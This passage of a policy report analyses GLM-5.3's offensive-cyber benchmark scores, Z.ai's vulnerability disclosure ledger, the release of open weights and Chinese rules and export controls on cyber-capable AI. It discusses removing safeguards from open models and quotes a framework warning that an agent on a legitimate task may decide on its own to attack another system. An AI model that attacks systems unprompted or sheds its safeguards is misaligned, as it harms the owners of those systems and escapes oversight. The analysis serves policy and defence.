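Wagner is right that the public justification matters, because a company that has delayed one model for safety will find it harder to release the next without explanation. His comparison with Glasswing is less exact. Both schemes give defenders a head start, but Anthropic kept its model restricted, whereas Z.ai announced roughly when the head start would end.

### Z.ai's scores, and the model it compared itself with

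The figures below are Z.ai's own. CyberGym mainly tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw, while ExploitBench and ExploitGym measure progress towards a working attack.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 77.2% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 24.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, two hours | 105 tasks | 29 tasks | 181 tasks | 216 tasks |
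| ExploitGym, six hours | 130 tasks | 39 tasks | 247 tasks | 293 tasks |

Press reports disagree about which Anthropic model earned the scores in the fourth column. Baptista and Chen, like eWeek, credit them to Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 that lacks the cyber safeguards and that Anthropic gives only to vetted organisations. Axios names Fable 5, as does *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis by the Italian technology company noze. The *GLM-5.3* card lists the same numbers under "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)", so according to Z.ai's published record the scores belong to Fable 5, including the 247 ExploitGym tasks that eWeek attributes to Mythos 5.

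The card doesn't define "fallback". It probably means another model took over when Fable 5 declined a task. If so, the safeguards may have lowered the score, and Mythos 5 could be further ahead of GLM-5.3 than the headlines suggested. Either way, the card does not support the claim that GLM-5.3 nearly matches Anthropic's restricted model.

GLM-5.3 leads Fable 5 on CyberGym by only 0.7 percentage points, or about 11 of 1,507 flaws. Z.ai ran the test once, so a second run could put Fable 5 ahead. The card also omits the difficulty level. noze points out that this can matter a lot, since in the original CyberGym paper one combination of agent and model reproduced 3.45% of the flaws with the least information and 17.12% with the most.

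As of 18 August, CyberGym's public leaderboard did not list GLM-5.3. Z.ai had submitted its earlier models there under its Chinese company name, Zhipu AI. GLM-4.7 scored 23.5%, GLM-5 43.2% and GLM-5.1 68.7%, so a jump to 84.5% for GLM-5.3 is believable.

GLM-5.3's score of 54.4% on ExploitBench is the average share of the 16 steps it completed on 41 browser flaws, so it doesn't mean that the model built a working attack on more than half of them. Z.ai ran three revisions of each task and counted a step if the model reached it in any of them, which it says is the official method. Some successes may also involve the wrong flaw. According to noze, ExploitBench found that models used the intended flaw in 36.4% to 83.1% of cases, depending on the model. Which flaw worked wouldn't matter to an attacker, but it should matter to a researcher measuring skill on a particular flaw.

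On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 solved 15% of the 869 tasks Z.ai used (the original has 898) in six hours. Z.ai adjusted each model's time to the typical speed of its service instead of using clock time, assuming 115 tokens (short pieces of text) a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Moonshot's Kimi K3. In two hours, GLM-5.3 could therefore use up to about 828,000 tokens and Kimi K3 about 288,000. The adjustment is a fair way to estimate what a customer would get, but part of GLM-5.3's lead over Kimi K3 comes from faster servers.

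The card describes in some detail how Z.ai ran its own model but gives much less detail on how the American ones were run, so its scores can't support fine comparisons across companies. The improvement over GLM-5.2 is large enough to be credible despite most of these doubts, and Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* (2026) gives some outside support from a different test.

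The weakness at exploits partly supports the defensive view, because a maintainer mainly needs to know where a flaw is and how to trigger it. But security teams also build exploits to judge which flaws to fix first. GLM-5.3 also improved most over its predecessor at exploitation, which is not what a developer would have hoped for in a purely defensive model.

### The disclosure ledger

Z.ai's ledger is meant to show what its models can do for software in use today, whereas a benchmark contains flaws that someone has already fixed. Z.ai worked with security teams in China, as SemiAnalysis also notes, to run the models on open-source projects. These include operating systems, browser engines, web applications and network protocols. Experts then reviewed and screened the results and removed duplicates, My Big Plunge reports.

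On 18 August noze counted 2,436 findings in 269 projects. The ledger listed 1,097 of them (45%) as critical or high in severity. My Big Plunge describes these 1,097 flaws as medium-to-high, but noze took its figures from the ledger.

Only 53 findings, or 2.2%, were public. The other 2,383 were under embargo. The totals had not changed since the launch four days earlier. The ledger is a live page, so these mid-August figures will now be out of date.

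A large embargo is normal on the fourth day of a disclosure programme, so the 2.2% does not show that Z.ai was keeping flaws to itself. Anthropic (2026) keeps a similar dashboard. By 2 November, months after it began, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%, although it has more money than Z.ai and closer ties to many of these projects.

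The two companies use "disclosed" differently. Anthropic counts a flaw as disclosed once it has told the maintainers, while Z.ai's 53 are flaws that the public can read about. Comparing Anthropic's 5,087 with Z.ai's 53 would therefore misleadingly make Z.ai look almost a hundred times more secretive.

Z.ai's ledger does not show how many of the embargoed flaws the maintainers already know about, which a fair comparison would require. My Big Plunge says that thousands of findings stayed under embargo while Z.ai notified the affected projects, which suggests the company was still working through the list. "Under embargo" may therefore cover both flaws for which maintainers are testing a patch and flaws they have never heard of, which are much worse for their users.

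The release of the weights makes this more pressing. An embargo works because it would take outsiders a lot of work to find the same flaw. Once Z.ai published GLM-5.3, anyone could run it on the same 269 projects and look for the same flaws. They wouldn't find all of them, because the partners added their own tools and expertise and some of the findings may come from earlier GLM models, but attackers need only a few. Judging by Anthropic's experience, two weeks was far too short to fix all 2,383 flaws, though it was long enough to fix some urgent ones.

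Z.ai could reply that attackers would soon get a comparable model anyway, since several Chinese laboratories publish the weights of strong models. That is a reasonable argument about the industry, but it doesn't explain why Z.ai had to release this model before more of the flaws it found were patched.

### The teams behind the findings

The ledger lists several submitters, although news reports often credit the whole total to Z.ai's models. The counts come from noze, and the percentages are calculated from them.

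| Submitter | Findings | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Clouditera Security | 1,364 | 56.0% |
| NASP laboratory, Tsinghua University | 325 | 13.3% |
| AOSP laboratory, Nankai University | 212 | 8.7% |
| NSFOCUS | 205 | 8.4% |
| Other submitters | 330 | 13.5% |

One company, Clouditera, supplied more than half of the findings. noze concludes that the numbers measure the output of a disclosure programme rather than the ability of a model. This is a useful correction because the ledger doesn't separate what GLM found unaided from what a partner's software or staff added. A security team with good tools might have found many of the same flaws with another model.

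The partners' work matters because AI systems raise many false alarms. In one campaign in the CyberGym paper, agents produced 759 crashes across 60 projects. Only 35 still occurred in the latest versions of the software, and people who checked those by hand confirmed nine zero-days, or about one for every 84 crashes. At that rate, Z.ai's total would have required about 205,000 crashes. The real number is surely lower, since newer models make fewer mistakes and not every flaw in a web application causes a crash, but somebody still had to sort the real flaws from the false alarms.

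NSFOCUS describes how such checks work in a technical report on its own CyberGym system. The system first runs the program with a debugger and a sanitizer, a tool that catches misuse of memory, and discards any suspected path to the flaw that the run doesn't confirm. It then builds the smallest input that should trigger the fault. If it gets stuck, it falls back on fuzzing, starting from files in a valid format. Finally, it tries the input on a clean copy of the vulnerable program. NSFOCUS developed this procedure for known flaws and doesn't say that its ledger findings went through the same steps. A similar routine for new flaws would still spare maintainers many worthless reports.

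Some of the partners have documented ties to the state. Tsinghua and Nankai are state universities, so their laboratories are linked to the government through ownership. The laboratories together submitted 537 findings, or 22% of the ledger. University researchers everywhere report bugs to open-source projects, so these submissions are not suspicious in themselves.

The relevant documents for checking whether the companies Clouditera and NSFOCUS have ties to the state are shareholder records, procurement notices and the membership lists of CNNVD and MIIT's databases. Being on Z.ai's ledger isn't evidence of such a tie.

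CNNVD's membership list would matter most, because its support units have quotas to fill. Each of the four named teams has enough entries in the ledger to meet even the top tier's quota of 35 flaws a year several times over. The whole ledger holds about a quarter more flaws than the yearly minimum that Cary and Del Rosso calculated for all 151 support units combined. The comparison shows how much AI has increased the supply of flaws, but it isn't evidence that any of them went to CNNVD.

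The choice of domestic partners also has an innocent explanation, since the 2021 vulnerability rules limit the sharing of unpublished flaws overseas. Z.ai could ask a team in Beijing to check an unpublished flaw in an Apache project, and it could tell Apache, but asking a security company in London for a second opinion would be a legal risk. Foreigners can join the programme as users of the model, but the law makes it hard for them to review its findings, even though foreign reviewers would be best placed to reassure other foreigners.

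### Open Source Shield

Z.ai plans to continue this work through Open Source Shield. According to Baptista and Chen, the company says it will audit selected open-source projects, give defenders access to its models and add code-auditing functions to ZCode, its programming product. Maintainers can have a GLM model scan their code. ChinaTechNews reports that Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code repositories.

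Many open-source projects depend on volunteers who cannot afford a professional audit, so free scanning would help them. But fixing flaws is harder than scanning for them, and volunteers who had no time to look for flaws would still have to write the fixes. The average project on Z.ai's ledger has nine findings, and noze warns that companies which adopt such tools without planning for verification will get "more reports, not more security". The programme would be most useful if Z.ai's partners also supplied tested patches.

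Maintainers also have reason to consider where the scan takes place. If Z.ai runs it, the company learns of the flaw at least as soon as the maintainer does, and Chinese security agencies could ask for its records. This changes little for a public repository, which Z.ai or anyone else can scan without permission, but it matters much more for a firm's private code.

Open weights avoid that problem. A hospital in Germany can run GLM-5.3 on its own machines without Z.ai learning what the hospital finds. The hardware is expensive, but perhaps not prohibitively. noze reports that a program called colibri ran GLM-5.2, which is the same size, in about 25 gigabytes of memory by reading parts of the model from disk as needed. This is slow, but a scan can run overnight.

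Findings are less likely to reach the Chinese state from a downloaded Chinese model than from an online one. A criminal who uses a downloaded model to scan a hospital's software gets the same privacy.

Z.ai also has business reasons to disclose flaws. Its shares fell by almost 4% on the day of the launch, and eWeek quotes Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, who called the company's finances "completely unsustainable". A ledger with more than a thousand serious flaws is good advertising for a company that needs paying customers. This doesn't make the findings false, but it gives Z.ai a reason to publish a large total before maintainers have had a chance to confirm or reject most of it.

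### 360 and Tulongfeng

The security company 360 also says it is strengthening defence. In June 2026 it said that Tulongfeng, its system for discovering vulnerabilities, had reached the level of Mythos. Baptista and Chen point out that Tulongfeng combines AI models with 360's security data and automated tools, whereas GLM-5.3 is a general coding model. They add that nobody had independently verified 360's claim.

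Caution is warranted because Benincasa had rated 360's AI system below Mythos only two months earlier, and one of the company's earlier claims had conflicted with Microsoft's credits. Tulongfeng is also hard for outsiders to assess because it is a combined system. If it finds a flaw, the credit might belong to the language model, 360's long experience of malware or an engineer who knew where to look. GLM-5.3 is easier to assess because anyone can now download and test it.

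360 says that state databases have accepted some of its reports. If database staff reproduced the flaws before accepting the reports, acceptance is better evidence of 360's competence than a press release, because the staff would have no obvious reason to flatter the company. But acceptance does not show that 360 told the software's maker. It also means that a state body has the report, which supports the critics' account of where Chinese findings go.

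Confirmation from the makers of the software would help 360's case. A vendor's security notice usually credits the finder, on a page that 360 doesn't control. The company's claimed total of nearly 1,000 flaws would be much more convincing if most of them had such a credit.

### Gaps in the record

Z.ai also keeps the ledger itself, deciding which findings to include, how severe to rate them and when to make them public. Outsiders can examine the 53 published flaws, but these may not be typical, because simple flaws in software with responsive maintainers tend to be published first. For the other 2,383, outsiders have to rely on what Z.ai and its partners say.

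The maintainers of the 269 projects could provide a check that Z.ai cannot control, because they know whether they have received a report, when it arrived and whether the flaw was real. A researcher could ask them without seeking technical details that are still under embargo. The defensive case would be much stronger if most had heard from Z.ai within days of the launch, but hard to sustain if many had heard nothing months later. The Linux kernel and Apache projects, which both appear in the ledger, have well-organised security teams and would be sensible places to start.

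The decision to publish the weights is harder to examine. Z.ai said that it would first complete security assessments and strengthen its safeguards, and its security partners took part in the evaluation. But it set the release date before the tests were done: noze quotes the launch announcement as promising the weights "in two weeks after launch". A company can honestly expect to finish its tests in two weeks, but setting the date in advance raises the question of what result would have delayed the release. Outsiders also do not know who gave the final approval, or whether any official had a say. Wagner's observation about growing sophistication applies to what Z.ai has said in public, which does not cover how it made this decision.

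The most serious gap is that the ledger does not show the order in which people learned of each flaw. It can show that a finding is under embargo without showing whether a state body has a copy, and the 2021 rules make it likely in some cases that one does. For example, if NSFOCUS sells a product that contains a component in which it has found a flaw, it must report the flaw to MIIT within two days of learning of it. NSFOCUS could properly make that report, tell the maintainers the same afternoon and list the flaw as embargoed, but the ledger would show only the embargo.

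Settling the matter would require each entry to show when someone confirmed the flaw, when the maintainers received the report and when any state body did. Some of this information probably exists already. If Z.ai's ledger counts as a platform that collects flaws, the six-month rule for logs means the company should still have its August records until at least February 2027. It could publish the dates for patched flaws without putting anybody at risk.

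Z.ai may not know all the dates, because a partner that reports to CNNVD under its own membership has no evident duty to tell Z.ai. The company could require partners to declare such reports before joining the ledger, though a partner might be reluctant to describe its dealings with the MSS in a public document.

Even a ledger that is kept honestly creates a security risk, because anyone who can read the full entries has details of more than two thousand flaws, many of them presumably unpatched. Anthropic's collection is just as tempting to a thief. Z.ai shares the work among at least four outside teams, and an intruder who got into Clouditera's systems could steal more than half of the list.

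## Can Beijing stop the release of a dangerous model?

Z.ai presented the two-week delay of GLM-5.3's weights as its own decision, and Chinese law did not clearly require the company to ask anyone before publishing them. According to *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026), an early-July note from the consultancy Trivium China, Chinese regulators had no standard way to block a model before release or to decide who could use it.

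Hogue-Spears reads the same rules differently in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*, written for compliance officers. He argues that China built its release gate in 2023, when it began to regulate generative AI services, and that Beijing could extend it to dangerous cyber abilities with a few additions.

The two readings are closer than they seem. Hogue-Spears accepts that the 2023 rules regulate services rather than models, and he expects open weights to be the "hardest call" for Beijing. He is right to single them out. Officials can end most of the danger from an online service by shutting it down after launch, but nobody can recall published weights. The government has to stop a dangerous open-weight model before the upload, so it needs to know what the model can do and when the company plans to publish it.

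### The filing regime

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, are binding on companies that offer generative AI to the public in China. Under Article 17, a service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a government security assessment and file its algorithm before it launches. Hogue-Spears reports that 346 services had filed with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) by April 2025.

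Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Fangda, write in *China Trends and Developments* that a typical product needs two filings, one with the central CAC for conventional algorithms such as search and ranking, and one with the provincial CAC for the generative part. The developer has to disclose its risk management, data protection, technical documentation, record keeping, human oversight and content moderation, along with assessments of robustness, accuracy and cybersecurity. The CAC can take down a public service whose developer hasn't filed, and is more likely to do so if the service has many users or produces illegal content.

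"Cybersecurity" in that list most naturally refers to whether the service itself is secure. A model that writes working exploits could presumably pass if outsiders can't break into it and its answers about politics are acceptable. Another trigger is based on reach rather than ability. AI companion services must undergo a security assessment at thresholds such as one million registered users. A code-auditing model with 200 corporate customers might be far more dangerous than a companion app, but it would have little effect on public opinion.

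Publishing weights mostly falls outside the regime, because uploading them is not a service to the Chinese public. If Moonshot uploads a model to Hugging Face, the CAC has no occasion to examine the weights first. A start-up in Chengdu that builds a public chatbot on the model has to file, but a bank that runs it for its own programmers does not, because the measures exclude internal tools. A criminal group abroad can download the same files without dealing with the CAC at all.

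The regime does give the CAC leverage, because the agency could suspend the online services that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all run. A company that depends on those services would hesitate to defy an instruction about weights. But the agency can only use this leverage on a release it knows about and considers dangerous.

Hogue-Spears would close the gap by adding requirements to the filing. Developers would disclose advanced cyber and autonomous abilities, control changes more tightly after retraining a model or connecting it to new tools, and accept conditions on who may use it. This is realistic for hosted services, since companies already hand over much of the paperwork. To cover weights, Beijing would also have to require approval to publish them. That new rule would be a bigger change than an extension of the old one for companies that have built their reputations on open release.

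### One law and several voluntary frameworks

Beyond the filing regime, most of what China has written about dangerous models is advice.

| Instrument | Force | Bearing on the release of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI services | Binding | Cover public services in China that use the weights, but not the upload |
| AI clause of the amended Cybersecurity Law | Binding law, but with no new duties for developers | None directly |
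| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 and 3.0 | Voluntary | Describe the risks and recommend measures |
| Practice guide to AI emergencies | Voluntary | Applies once something has gone wrong |
| AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 | Voluntary | Offers tests for misuse in dangerous domains |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework | Voluntary | Offers risk thresholds that a developer can adopt |

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, is the least useful of these for stopping a release. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, calls its AI clause mainly a policy signal. The clause creates no new binding obligations for developers and does not directly address the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. Hogue-Spears cites it as evidence that Beijing prefers to extend existing instruments rather than pass a separate AI law, which is fair, but it doesn't show that this extension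 gives officials any power over a model.

The ban on releasing attack tools in the 2021 vulnerability rules comes closer to covering such a release. A company that trained a model only to write exploits and then published the weights might well break it. General coding models like GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 have too many ordinary uses to count easily as attack tools, though a determined ministry could try to apply the ban to them.

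The AI Safety Governance Framework shows what officials worry about. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued version 2.0 in September 2025 as non-binding guidance. It grades systems by intelligence and scale of use, and recommends human-controlled circuit breakers. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern over the abuse of open-source models and the loss of control over AI.

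Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026, the day after Chen Yixin's article on AI risks. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 drafted it with research institutes and companies, under the CAC's guidance. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that users can remove or weaken an open-source model's safeguards and that nobody can repair all the copies at once. It describes attackers giving orders in ordinary language, spreading autonomous cyber weapons and overwhelming defences built on fixed rules. It also warns that an agent carrying out a legitimate task may decide on its own to attack another system.

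The framework criticizes closed models almost as sharply as open ones, arguing that their safety rules are opaque and that outsiders struggle to audit them. The drafters evidently see risks in open weights but do not consider closed models the obvious solution.

Such guidance can become harder to ignore over time. According to the Korean news site OhmyNews, the framework feeds into national standards, then into rules for particular industries, and finally into companies' own risk grading. Version 3.0 adds a five-level grading scheme and proposals for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test products under supervision. A developer that ignored all this would break no law, but would have to explain why after an accident.

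China also has tests for dangerous abilities. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under MIIT, released its AI Safety Benchmark 2.0. AI Safety in China reports that it now covers deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains. TC260's 2025 practice guide on emergencies explains how to classify and respond to AI security incidents, which would help officials after a harmful release but not before one.

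Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI went further in their voluntary framework for frontier risks, which sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for risks that developers should not accept. Concordia also runs a monitoring platform that, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, tracks models from 15 leading developers for cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. In August 2026 AI Safety in China announced that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold, though no agency is required to act when this happens.

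Companies rarely publish results from such tests. The Bulgarian news site Actualno cites an October analysis by SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies, which found published safety test results for only 3.6% of them, or about 31. Some companies may test privately, but a regulator could not have learned much about the safety of most of these models from what their makers published.

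### Control without a written procedure

Many people who know China well regard the missing procedure as a technicality. Graham Webster, editor of Stanford's DigiChina project on Chinese technology policy, writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the government "certainly has the ability" to stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, by legal or other means.

The record supports him on the state's power over companies, which surely extends to making a company postpone uploading a model. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company, days before trading was due to start. In 2021 the CAC ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing app DiDi days after the company listed in New York. In April 2026, Hogue-Spears writes, the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its roughly $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI agent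 start-up, after the deal had closed.

Routine consultation before a model's release is much less well documented. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a set of forecasts from July 2026, says developers keep in regular informal contact with regulators. Aqib, who co-wrote it, expects a company with an unusually dangerous model to seek informal approval first, for fear of a crackdown if it moved too quickly. That is plausible, but he gives no example of a release that officials approved, delayed or stopped in this way. The article mentions Ant and DiDi only in one of its fictional scenarios, to explain why companies would obey.

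The best-reported contact is the Commerce Ministry's talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about overseas access. Reuters based its account of them on anonymous sources. According to CNAS (2026), an American think tank, the options went as far as barring public release. Officials were therefore still discussing in the summer of 2026 whether to acquire or use this power, which suggests that they were not already using it routinely on every strong model.

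Informal control also depends on what companies choose to tell officials. Lily, also writing in ChinaTalk, points out that everyone with the technical expertise to brief the government also has a stake in the AI race. An engineer who wants to publish a model is unlikely to say much about its ability to hack browsers. A fixed test for cyber ability with a fixed threshold would reduce this problem, but China's binding rules contain neither.

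### The release of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 for public use on 16 July 2026, nine days after the Reuters report on the ministry's talks. On 17 July, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control, and he also encouraged open source. Moonshot uploaded the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). Any officials who wanted to keep the weights private had eleven days between the two releases to intervene.

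Webster concludes that Beijing did not regard the open release of Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 or GLM-5.2 as an unacceptable risk. He may be right, but only if officials had assessed the models. According to Aqib, the government does not seem to monitor releases for cyber or biological capabilities. If so, Beijing's silence about Kimi K3 may mean only that no official had tested it. The early upload doesn't show whether officials had assessed the model, because a company could publish early either after a quick approval or because it needed none.

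Even an official who had examined the model had good reasons to allow its release. Webster cites an American and British government analysis that found leading Chinese models well behind the top American ones in offensive cyber abilities. Officials could therefore expect the Americans to run into new dangers first. Open models also bring China customers and goodwill, and let it put pressure on American companies' expensive business models.

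Cheung and Wang also report that a senior engineer at Z.ai said publishing weights changes little. He argued that most people can't run such a model at a scale that would threaten China, and that the United States, which has enough computing power to do so, already has better models. His argument leaves out well-funded criminals, who don't have access to the best American models and would gain a good deal from a free Chinese one.

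Webster doubts that a better model alone would change Beijing's mind. An attacker also needs skill and resources, and China's networks were already vulnerable to foreign states. He thinks officials will step in when they see a risk that outweighs the benefits and cannot be reduced in other ways. This is a sensible forecast of how officials would decide, but developers can't tell from it how much risk would make officials act.

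Kimi K3 is therefore a weak test of whether Beijing can stop a release. Moonshot published the weights of one of the world's strongest open models in July 2026 without any visible government intervention. Neither Moonshot nor the CAC has disclosed enough about any review to show whether the government would have stopped the release of a more dangerous model.

### Proposals for binding rules

Chinese legal scholars have proposed legal limits on what AI developers may open-source. At a roundtable held in May by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers. Developers would register basic open-source technology with the authorities. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment, and developers would in principle not open-source the most sensitive technology. Huang Li, another scholar, wants a list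 of models whose weights nobody may publish, including any whose parameters could be used to find system vulnerabilities.

Cheung and Wang think Beijing is converging on tiers of this kind. They note that a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining the idea to the public by late July, but acknowledge that the proposals had not reached legislation. Chen's scheme is workable if someone defines the tiers. Huang's test is far too broad. Most good coding models can now find some vulnerabilities, so applying the test literally would end the open release of the models that Chinese companies are best known for.

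Announcement 48, with its proposed export controls and interim registration, has since given MOFCOM a formal role in these decisions, so Trivium's July description is now incomplete. The broader domestic rules remain unfinished. On 31 July Jiang Yi, a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency), promised to speed up work on an AI law and to set up systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response (Tang, 2026, *AI-related industries maintain over 30% growth in H1*).

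Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in the same agency's department for innovation and high technology, gave more detail on 3 November. According to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*, the government plans safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI systems at every stage from development to operation. It will also speed up legislation on data, computing power and algorithms, and review the rules regularly. Companies would get transition periods and sandboxes for particular industries. In return, developers and operators would have to manage risks better and be open about safety hazards, incidents and vulnerabilities.

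Standards for the whole life of a model could apply just before publication, a stage the 2023 measures don't cover. But Wang did not announce a power to block a release, and he said that China would continue to encourage open AI in the five-year plan that runs to 2030. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues had cautioned a year earlier, in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), that the state's substantial support for open weights might not last, but by Wang's account it has so far.

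His remarks on disclosure are harder to interpret. If he meant flaws in AI products, developers would have to disclose more about their own systems. If he also meant flaws that their models find in other people's software, the new rules would have to fit with the 2021 ban on publishing a flaw before the provider has dealt with it. Sina's report of the press conference quotes him calling for countries to cooperate in notifying each other of vulnerabilities. He added that a Chinese model had recently helped to handle an international security incident, presumably referring to Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2, so the planning agency was by then making the same argument as Z.ai.

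The National Data Administration followed in late November with draft opinions on data rules for AI. According to the Hong Kong financial service etnet, AI companies would have to take reasonable measures against generating content that endangers national security, set up emergency procedures and handle complaints. A company that had taken such measures could cite them to reduce its liability. The draft's term for these companies is "technology providers", which might include a developer whose weights other people run. But the draft is open for consultation, and it covers what models produce rather than whether anyone may publish them.

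### DeepSeek's own threshold

The most specific Chinese test so far for withholding a model's weights comes from a company, DeepSeek. Its voluntary policy, published on 3 December 2026, allows it to keep weights private when it can't show a sufficient margin of safety. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that approving a model for the company's website or programming interface does not approve it for download. DeepSeek also plans to test candidates for download with its online service's protections switched off, which is closer to what someone who downloaded the files would have.

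The policy has three levels, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. A first-level model is weaker in a given field than the strongest open models, and DeepSeek can publish it after ordinary checks. A second-level model equals or beats those open models but trails the best closed ones, so it needs a further risk assessment and approval from an internal ethics committee. A third-level model matches or beats the best closed models in at least one dangerous field. DeepSeek must document the safety margin before publishing it, or else delay the release, substitute another version or limit some abilities.

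This is a change for DeepSeek, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July that even the most powerful models would be open, according to AiF's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?* The policy also covers the upload, which the filing regime misses, by treating it as a separate decision.

The levels depend on what other developers have released, which is a weakness. If Moonshot published a model that could reliably take over browsers, an equally dangerous DeepSeek model would be level two at most, as long as closed systems stayed ahead, and a slightly weaker one would be level one. Each company could then use the others' releases to justify its own. A fixed threshold for cyber ability would avoid this, but only a regulator could impose one on every company. Outsiders also cannot check the margin of safety, because DeepSeek documents it internally.

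### ChinaTalk's three scenarios

The ChinaTalk forecasts are about the first Chinese model to match Claude Mythos, a hypothetical future "GLM 6" from Z.ai. In the first scenario, Z.ai uploads the weights within hours of the launch. Beijing accepts the resulting attacks in exchange for worldwide adoption, but starts checking later models for cyber ability before release.

In the second, Z.ai proposes a Chinese version of Project Glasswing to the CAC. Ministries and large state companies get the model first and use it to repair their own systems, while the MSS uses it to look for flaws to exploit abroad. Officials then put off a wider release because nobody wants to be held responsible for the consequences. Trusted technology companies get access after two months and other Chinese firms some months later, and the public gets weakened weights.

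In the third scenario, companies have to report every major update and give the government exclusive access to the full model, which it uses for defence and other purposes. Z.ai sells a weakened version to everyone else. The four authors disagree sharply about the odds.

| Author | Open release | Access in stages | State monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
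| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene | 30% | 25% | 45% |

Jordan expects a staged release because the gains from open release, in goodwill and influence, are diffuse, while the harm falls on a security state that doesn't want to share hacking tools. He thinks Xi learned from the crackdown on technology companies that the state can't produce such breakthroughs alone, which makes a monopoly less likely. Lily adds that some leaders want Chinese programmers to have the best tools available. Aqib raised his odds of open release after seeing Kimi K3 come out "without any fuss". But he was writing on about 18 July, before Moonshot had uploaded the weights, so objections could still have followed.

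Unlike the others, Irene thinks Beijing is too cautious to let a dangerous model spread. She points out that China kept its nuclear and satellite programmes secret for years. She thinks a model would be easier to hide than a mine or a factory, because nobody outside China knows how much computing power it has or what its data centres are running.

None of the scenarios has been properly tested, because no Chinese developer has shown that its model matches Mythos. GLM-5.3 came closest on the published figures but still trailed Mythos Preview at building exploits.

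Events since July fit a mixture of the first two scenarios. The open upload of Kimi K3 fits the first. The release of GLM-5.3 partly fits the second, since security partners got the sensitive functions before the public got the weights, but Z.ai ran the scheme and no ministry is known to have had first use of the model. DeepSeek's policy also allows for staged publication. Actualno reports that Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber abilities, which resemble the weakened public versions in the second and third scenarios. In each case the company appears to have made the choice, whereas ChinaTalk expected the state to drive it.

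Nothing public points to a state monopoly, but that is weak evidence against one, since it would be kept secret. Irene puts the probability of one at 45% and says that outsiders won't find out. Her account suggests that they might, though, because China has few star AI researchers, they know each other well, and many have worked abroad. Colleagues would probably notice if a dozen of them stopped publishing and travelling at the same time.

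## The case for export controls on cyber-capable AI, and how developers responded

Reuters reported in July 2026 that MOFCOM, in talks with Alibaba, Z.ai and ByteDance, had considered options as strict as barring public release. On 16 October, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a milder plan, Announcement 48. It would put export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, but developers could still publish most models' weights.

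That day, MOFCOM's spokesperson told reporters that the ministries had listened to the main companies before publishing the draft. The spokesperson didn't name the companies, but the remark fits the Reuters account, so the largest developers probably knew roughly what was coming well before October.

### The ministry's argument

MOFCOM's main concern is misuse. Its spokesperson singled out AI that writes malicious code and then keeps altering it. Security software often recognises malware by its resemblance to earlier samples, so a program that an AI rewrites for each target could evade detection. The spokesperson warned that attackers could use such tools against critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems. If criminals or other non-state groups obtained them, they would endanger other countries as well as China. The ministry wants controls to prevent this and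 to keep AI under human control.

There is a reasonable case for controlling exports in particular, because Chinese police can arrest someone who misuses a tool in Shenzhen but can do little about a buyer abroad. But an export rule does not restrain users inside China, including the state's own hackers.

The spokesperson also presented the controls as compatible with openness, saying that most AI technology would remain freely exportable, that other major economies restrict the same fields, and that the list is not aimed at any country. MOFCOM has borrowed at least one detail from abroad. The draft's threshold for computing power is the same as the one in President Biden's 2023 order on AI, according to a close reading by ChinaTalk (2026).

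### Prohibited and restricted technologies

Announcement 48 would add the 40 technologies to an existing catalogue of prohibited and restricted technologies. CSET (2025) explains in its translation of the current catalogue that companies may not export prohibited technologies under any circumstances. They need a licence to export restricted ones. In *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six prohibitions and 17 restrictions among the AI entries.

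The American law firm Akin gives the fullest English list of them in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). These are the entries that matter most for cyber-capable models:

| Technology | Proposed status |
|---|---|
| AI that generates malicious code and adapts it to avoid detection, if it meets set thresholds and can attack infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Prohibited |
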